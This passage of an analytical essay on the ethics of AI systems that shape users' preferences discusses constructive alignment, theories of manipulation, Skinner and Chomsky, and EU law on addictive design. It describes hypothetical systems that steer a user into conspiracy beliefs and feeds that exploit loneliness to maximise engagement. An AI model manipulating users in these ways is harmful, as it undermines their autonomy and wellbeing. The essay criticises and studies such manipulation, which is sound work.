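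The strongest reply is that she can learn the value of an experience from other people without knowing how it feels. If 30 per cent of parents like her rate parenthood 1 and 70 per cent rate it 5, her expected value is 3.8. An AI system with records of many users might make such estimates better than she could.

But the people giving these ratings have already changed. Paul imagines a person whose friends have all become vampires and enthusiastically recommend it. Their reports may be honest and accurate about how they feel now, but they don't show that she has a reason to join them. Similarly, a survey of believers would correctly predict that Bob will be glad he became one.

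In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster argued that people's existing desires can shrink to fit what is available to them, without their noticing or choosing it, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Satisfying such desires is poor evidence that a person is doing well. Suppose Ruth stopped wanting to go to concerts during years when she couldn't afford them. An app that served her current preferences would never mention the free concerts nearby, and neither would one that served the preferences she would have without the app.

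Donald Bruckner replied in 2009 that many adapted preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own endorsement can distinguish them from the fox's. A runner who takes up swimming after an injury, and comes to love it, has no reason to distrust her new preference. Elster also allowed that people can sensibly train themselves to want what they can have. Endorsement is a good test for the swimmer because nobody has manipulated her judgement, but it works badly for Bob, who would endorse his beliefs once he held them.

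### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that designers govern how preferences develop without first choosing one version of a person to serve. They regard influence as normal and unavoidable, and note that schools and public-health campaigns set out to shape what people want. They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always satisfies it. In their model, a system acts to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within limits on how it may change her. The model tracks beliefs separately from preferences and divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values.

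Kanwal and Tran don't apply their five constraints to Bob, but his case is a good test of them.

*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers. It might block a partial conversion that left Bob craving conspiracy videos while still valuing careful thinking, but it could allow a complete conversion that changed every layer.

*Reflective endorsement* requires that the person not regret what happened, judging by her final preferences. Bob's case easily meets this constraint, because as a believer he approves of every push. The constraint has the same weakness as final reward. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a longer period, which would help if the period included times before the pushes began.

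*Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from where they would be under a baseline policy. Suppose Bob's original preferences are scored 0 and a believer's are scored 1. If the baseline is inaction, pushing Bob moves him from 0 to 1 in one step, so any limit below 1 per step forbids it. However, the limit applies to expected preferences, so a limit of 0.1 would allow a system to take a one-in-ten chance of converting Bob permanently, provided that the separate limit on total change was high enough. If the system did this to a million users like him, about 100,000 would become believers.

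This constraint would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana, because her case has the same structure. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, such as what a human tutor would do for a student. If the baseline for Diana is a human coach who would nudge her, the trainer may nudge her too. But if the baseline for Bob is an ordinary feed that would have shown him conspiracy theories anyway, pushing him also becomes acceptable, so choosing the baseline involves much of the moral judgement.

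*Epistemic integrity* forbids a system from increasing factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, this rules out pushing Bob but still allows the trainer to nudge Diana truthfully. This rule can separate the two cases because it uses information about beliefs, which the scores don't contain. But someone has to decide which theories are false, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is limited.

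*Empowerment* recommends that a system keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. In the simple example, Bob recovers as soon as the pushing stops, so he seems to lose few options. A real believer might fall out with friends and stop trusting other sources of information, which would be a serious loss. Kanwal and Tran give no exact rule for how much narrowing of a person's options is too much.

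They also acknowledge that inaction is a poor baseline when a person's preferences are already developing in a harmful way, as in addiction. Elster's argument raises the same problem for less dramatic cases, such as Ruth's lost interest in concerts. To help in these cases, a designer has to judge that some changes would be improvements.

The proposal gives the least guidance on influence that involves no falsehood. Suppose a feed showed Bob accurate football news until he cared about little else. He would hold no false beliefs and might be glad of the change. Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline and the limits on influence, which would mainly determine whether this influence was acceptable.

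## When influencing what people want is wrong

Parents teach children to like vegetables, music teachers pass on a love of Bach, and doctors persuade patients to want a treatment they dreaded. Few people object to any of this. So if a feed changes Ruth's tastes, a critic has to find something wrong with how or why it changed them, beyond the change itself.

Three cases are useful to compare. In the first, as in the steering experiments, a designer times the rewards in a two-button task so that participants come to favour one button, although both carry the same number of rewards. In the second, Ruth installs an app to help her exercise, and the app learns which prompts work. In the third, a company chooses engagement as the goal for a feed, which learns by trial and error what keeps Ruth scrolling, without anyone choosing its methods.

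### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. One idea is that it bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). But someone being guilt-tripped still deliberates, so taking "bypass" literally excludes much of what people call manipulation. If any non-rational influence counts, the definition is too broad, because it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a date.

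On this account, whether the button trick is wrong depends on how people learn. If participants store estimates of each button's value, the schedule gives them a misleading sample of evidence, and they reason from it. If rewards strengthen a tendency to press without any estimate of value, their reasoning plays no part. Yet most of us can judge the trick without knowing how participants learn. Massimo Renzo's version avoids this problem. He thinks a manipulator turns a person's ability to respond to reasons against her. Participants were trying to find the better button, and the schedule influenced them through that effort.

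Joel Rudinow proposed a second account in 1978, that manipulators deceive people or play on a supposed weakness. A feed that has learned that Ruth scrolls longest when she is lonely fits this account well. But the exercise app may also have learned when she is easiest to influence, and it uses this for a goal she chose. Distinguishing the two under Rudinow's account requires some view of what is good for her.

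*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) adds secrecy as a condition. It defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how she decides. This explains what is wrong with the button, because the participants didn't know that the designer wanted them to prefer it. The usual objection is that manipulation can be obvious, as nagging and peer pressure are. A red badge that counts unread messages is also in plain sight, as is a "streak" that Ruth loses if she skips a day.

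Michael Klenk describes manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator doesn't care whether his method shows someone a reason to do what he wants. This is narrower than indifference to her interests, since a designer could care a great deal about Ruth's health but not about whether she sees why she should walk.

Klenk's account suits the feed because it doesn't require anyone to intend the particular influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever increases engagement. One could say that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone because it has no intentions. One could also fault its designers for taking too little care to rule out manipulative methods, which seems the better answer to the extent that they could have foreseen the problem. A company that tests thousands of variations and measures only minutes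 of use has chosen not to find out how those variations influence people.

| What makes influence manipulative | Reward schedule | Exercise app | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses reason | Only if rewards act without changing an estimate | If a prompt triggers a habit | Sometimes, as when the next clip plays by itself |
| It exploits a weakness | It exploits missing information | Perhaps, but for her own goal | If it targets loneliness or fatigue |
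| It is hidden | Yes | Not if the app explains its methods | Partly |
| It is careless about her reasons | Yes | If designers reward only her steps | Yes |

None of the four definitions clearly permits the app while condemning the button and the feed. Some philosophers have given up on a definition, and Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence people object to, and whether influence with that feature is a problem. The objection to the button concerns its secrecy, and the objection to the feed mostly concerns carelessness, along with any harm that results.

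Harm doesn't fully explain why manipulation is wrong. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most people would probably forgive the friend but still think it would have been better to find another way. Likewise, if a truthful reminder works nearly as well as a message that makes Ruth feel guilty, the app's designers have a reason to use the reminder, even if she would benefit from either.

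### Treating a person as a mechanism

A more basic objection to conditioning is that it treats people as devices to operate. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and so will use a bad reason if it works. The objection goes back to Kant, who held that we owe people respect as rational agents. Dezfouli and colleagues' program, which timed rewards to steer people's choices, is an almost literal example of operating people as devices.

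But people often want to be influenced this way. A man who is afraid of spiders may ask a therapist to expose him to them gradually until the fear fades. Arguing with him would be useless, because he already believes the spiders are harmless. The therapist changes his fear through conditioning rather than reasoning, but he chose the therapy to overcome that fear, understands roughly how it works and can stop.

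The objection applies to conditioning that replaces a person's judgement, and much less to conditioning that she directs. Renzo would add that a kind motive doesn't remove the objection. Someone who manipulates Ruth for her own good still imposes the goal of success on her, when it was up to her whether to try. That complaint would be fair if her employer had installed the exercise app on her phone.

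### Skinner and Chomsky

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards shape behaviour, thought the contrast between persons and mechanisms was a mistake. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he argued that people invoke an inner "autonomous man" to explain behaviour whose causes they don't know. As science finds those causes in a person's genes and surroundings, less is left for the inner man to explain. On Skinner's view, declining to control people's behaviour doesn't set them free, because other influences, such as advertisers, friends or accident, still control it.

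Skinner therefore wanted a technology of behaviour that would design those conditions deliberately. He thought that defenders of freedom had been effective against punishment and threats but had little to offer against control by reward, which people don't try to escape. He knew that reward can be used to exploit people, as in gambling. His safeguard was *countercontrol*, the ability of the people being controlled to affect the controller in return. He ultimately judged a culture's practices by whether they helped it survive.

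Noam Chomsky replied in *The Case Against B. F. Skinner*, published in the *New York Review of Books* the same year. He mainly objected that the programme had no science behind it. In the laboratory, "reinforcement" has a fairly exact meaning. Skinner extended the word to whatever a person likes, wants or finds persuasive, and Chomsky argued that in this loose sense Skinner's claims were either trivial or unsupported. Skinner's scheme also left no room for the difference between convincing someone with a good argument and getting her to agree by other means. Chomsky also thought the scheme had no moral content, so that it suited a libertarian as well as a fascist and gave no grounds for objecting to a well-run police state.

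Chomsky was right that "reinforcement" was used loosely, and the same problem affects any theory that lets people assume an unnoticed reward whenever they need one. But his first point is less reassuring than it might have seemed in 1971, because designers can now steer choices in simple tasks without a complete science of behaviour, or even a correct explanation of why their methods work.

Skinner's argument also has a gap, because even if something always controls behaviour, it doesn't follow that any particular person may control it. His own safeguard, countercontrol, separates the cases rather well. Ruth can delete the exercise app, and the company loses a customer. She can delete the feed too, but her friends and the group chat are on it, so she would lose far more by leaving than the company would. The participants at the two buttons had no countercontrol over an aim they didn't know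 about.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

One can think that some influence is unavoidable without accepting Skinner's psychology. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and patients are more likely to agree when they hear about a 90 per cent survival rate than a 10 per cent fatality rate. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. More generally, Kanwal and Tran point out that any system that structures interaction makes some actions easier and others harder. A chronological feed, for example, favours people who post often.

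Defenders of deliberately designing people's choices argue that people will be influenced anyway, so it is better to influence them well. If a cafeteria manager put food out at random, sweets might end up at eye level, and customers would be no freer. Public-health campaigns rest on similar reasoning, since tobacco companies had been shaping what smokers wanted for decades before any government tried to.

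The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that non-rational influence doesn't become acceptable to use on purpose just because some of it is bound to happen. For example, Jones can't help bumping into people on a crowded train on his way to a job interview, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

The story counts less against the cafeteria manager than against the feed. Jones could have stood still, but the manager has to put something at eye level, and ignoring what she knows about the effects wouldn't show respect for her customers. Having to choose can justify picking one of the available options, but it doesn't justify adding influence that could have been left out. Ruth's feed must show posts in some order, but the company doesn't have to learn which order keeps her up latest.

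### What consent covers

Ruth agreed to let the app help her exercise. Suppose it then learns that she walks most after a message hinting that her friends are disappointed in her. She agreed to the goal, but probably not to being influenced in this way. A patient who consents to a knee repair hasn't consented to every way of doing it, and doctors have to explain the procedure they propose.

It is harder to consent to a system that learns, because nobody knows at the start which methods it will find. Ruth can't approve the disappointed-friends message in advance if the system's designers haven't thought of it. She could agree to a range of methods, such as reminders and praise but no guilt and nothing false, and the designers could limit the system to those. She would probably walk fewer steps as a result. She should also be able to withdraw her consent, since what she agreed to in January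 is a poor guide to what she accepts in June.

Approval afterwards sometimes seems to make up for missing consent. A man whose friends drag him to a dance class may be grateful a year later. But Bob's gratitude for his conspiracy theories counts for little, because the system altered the judgement behind it. It would count for more if he still approved after learning exactly how the system had changed him, spending time away from it, and hearing from people who disagreed. Even then, his approval might show only that the designer took a risk he had no right to take and it turned out well.

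Alan Strudler suggests that influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. By that test, telling participants about the reward schedule would make the influence much less manipulative. Those who knew that the designer had hidden the other button's rewards could look for them, and any who kept pressing the target would at least be doing so knowingly.

Telling Ruth how the feed works may remove only the secrecy. She can read that the company selects posts to keep her scrolling, believe it, and keep scrolling. If a habit or a craving keeps her there, knowing about it doesn't weaken it much, just as a smoker can know what nicotine does and still crave it. A control that switches off endless scrolling lets her act on the information, provided she can find the control and the feature stays off.

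### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, has tried to explain what makes a change in a person's values legitimate. Ammann looks at how the change happened rather than evaluating the new values, because the person may judge the change differently by their earlier standards than by their later ones.

In Ammann's examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he hears in jazz what a friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make her love it. Finley has no view of jazz but becomes obsessed after a recommender system suggests one jazz video after another for a few weeks. Most people would find Daniel's change unproblematic and Elsa's objectionable, even though both end up with the same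 taste.

Ammann suggests that the difference depends on how much the person determines the process herself and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point, while the cult worked to take that ability away from Elsa. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley into watching, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and the platform serves a company's interests and may encourage compulsive use.

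By this standard, the exercise app is acceptable if Ruth can change or stop it, and the feed is in about the same position as Finley. The standard can also distinguish Diana's trainer from the system that pushes Bob, if she set the trainer up herself. The button is harder to judge because participants could press whatever they liked but couldn't correct for an influence they hadn't noticed. Being able to stop an influence therefore has to include some way of knowing it exists.

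One reader objected that some good changes can't be interrupted, like crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. The reader saw no reason why being unable to turn back should matter if the person would endorse the change both beforehand and later, with fuller knowledge. Ammann accepts that the criterion will rule out some good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. But Ammann thinks the risks of giving up the criterion are worse.

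Children are a harder problem, and Ammann recognises this by naming parenting and education as places to test the account. A four-year-old doesn't direct her upbringing and can't opt out of it. Perhaps what matters is whether her parents are building her ability to question what they taught her. That criterion would fit ordinary judgements about good and bad schools, but it isn't part of Ammann's account.

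### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits two kinds of manipulation by AI systems. The first is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in a way that appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. The second is exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

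A company can break the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems without intending harm, because the ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour either as their objective or as an effect. The word "purposefully" in the ban seems to require intent, but the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 give it a broad meaning. Under them, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone wanting it to, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their examples of prohibited exploitation include a game that uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to make children play compulsively. Persuasion can still be lawful, as with recommendations that are transparent and that users can control.

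Recent action on addictive design has come under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

- In February 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Act. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports its view that "rewarding" users with new content through infinite scroll could push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings meritless. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of global turnover, or about $11 billion if its parent company reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.
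- In July, preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram followed. The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*.
- In November, it told TikTok to change its recommendation feed, which it said risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected this as "fundamentally inaccurate", as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports.

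The company can respond to a preliminary finding, and the Commission must reach a final decision before it can impose a fine.

Two proposed EU laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, would go further. They are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026). The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026, would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA already has a similar ban, but it has large exceptions and covers only online platforms, whereas the new ban would cover every trader with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Users would also be able to disable features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect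 consumers from online scams* (2026).

Consumer law has traditionally protected people's decisions to buy things, but Ruth buys nothing when she scrolls. The proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service also counts as a "transactional decision". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome that clarification and the recognition that vulnerability can come from people's circumstances as well as from age or disability.

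Letting users switch off manipulative or addictive features may not address the main cause of those features. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that such designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, a company that loses endless scrolling will have a strong incentive to look for a replacement.

Article 5 of the AI Act wouldn't cover the two-button experiment, because losing a few cents isn't significant harm and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. It could cover a casino that used a learned schedule to keep customers betting more than they could afford. It wouldn't cover the exercise app unless the app caused significant harm, for example by driving someone with an eating disorder to exercise dangerously. But the proposed ban on manipulative interfaces doesn't require significant harm,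 so it could cover the message about Ruth's disappointed friends.

The feed could fall under Article 5, but a regulator would have to show that it impaired people's decisions and was at least likely to cause significant harm. The DSA is easier to apply because it makes the largest platforms responsible for the risks of their design. Probably neither law would cover a small music app that slowly turned Ruth into a jazz lover because jazz was cheap to license, if it did so without telling her anything false or making her listen compulsively. Under the Digital Fairness Act, a court would have to decide whether the app had manipulated her.
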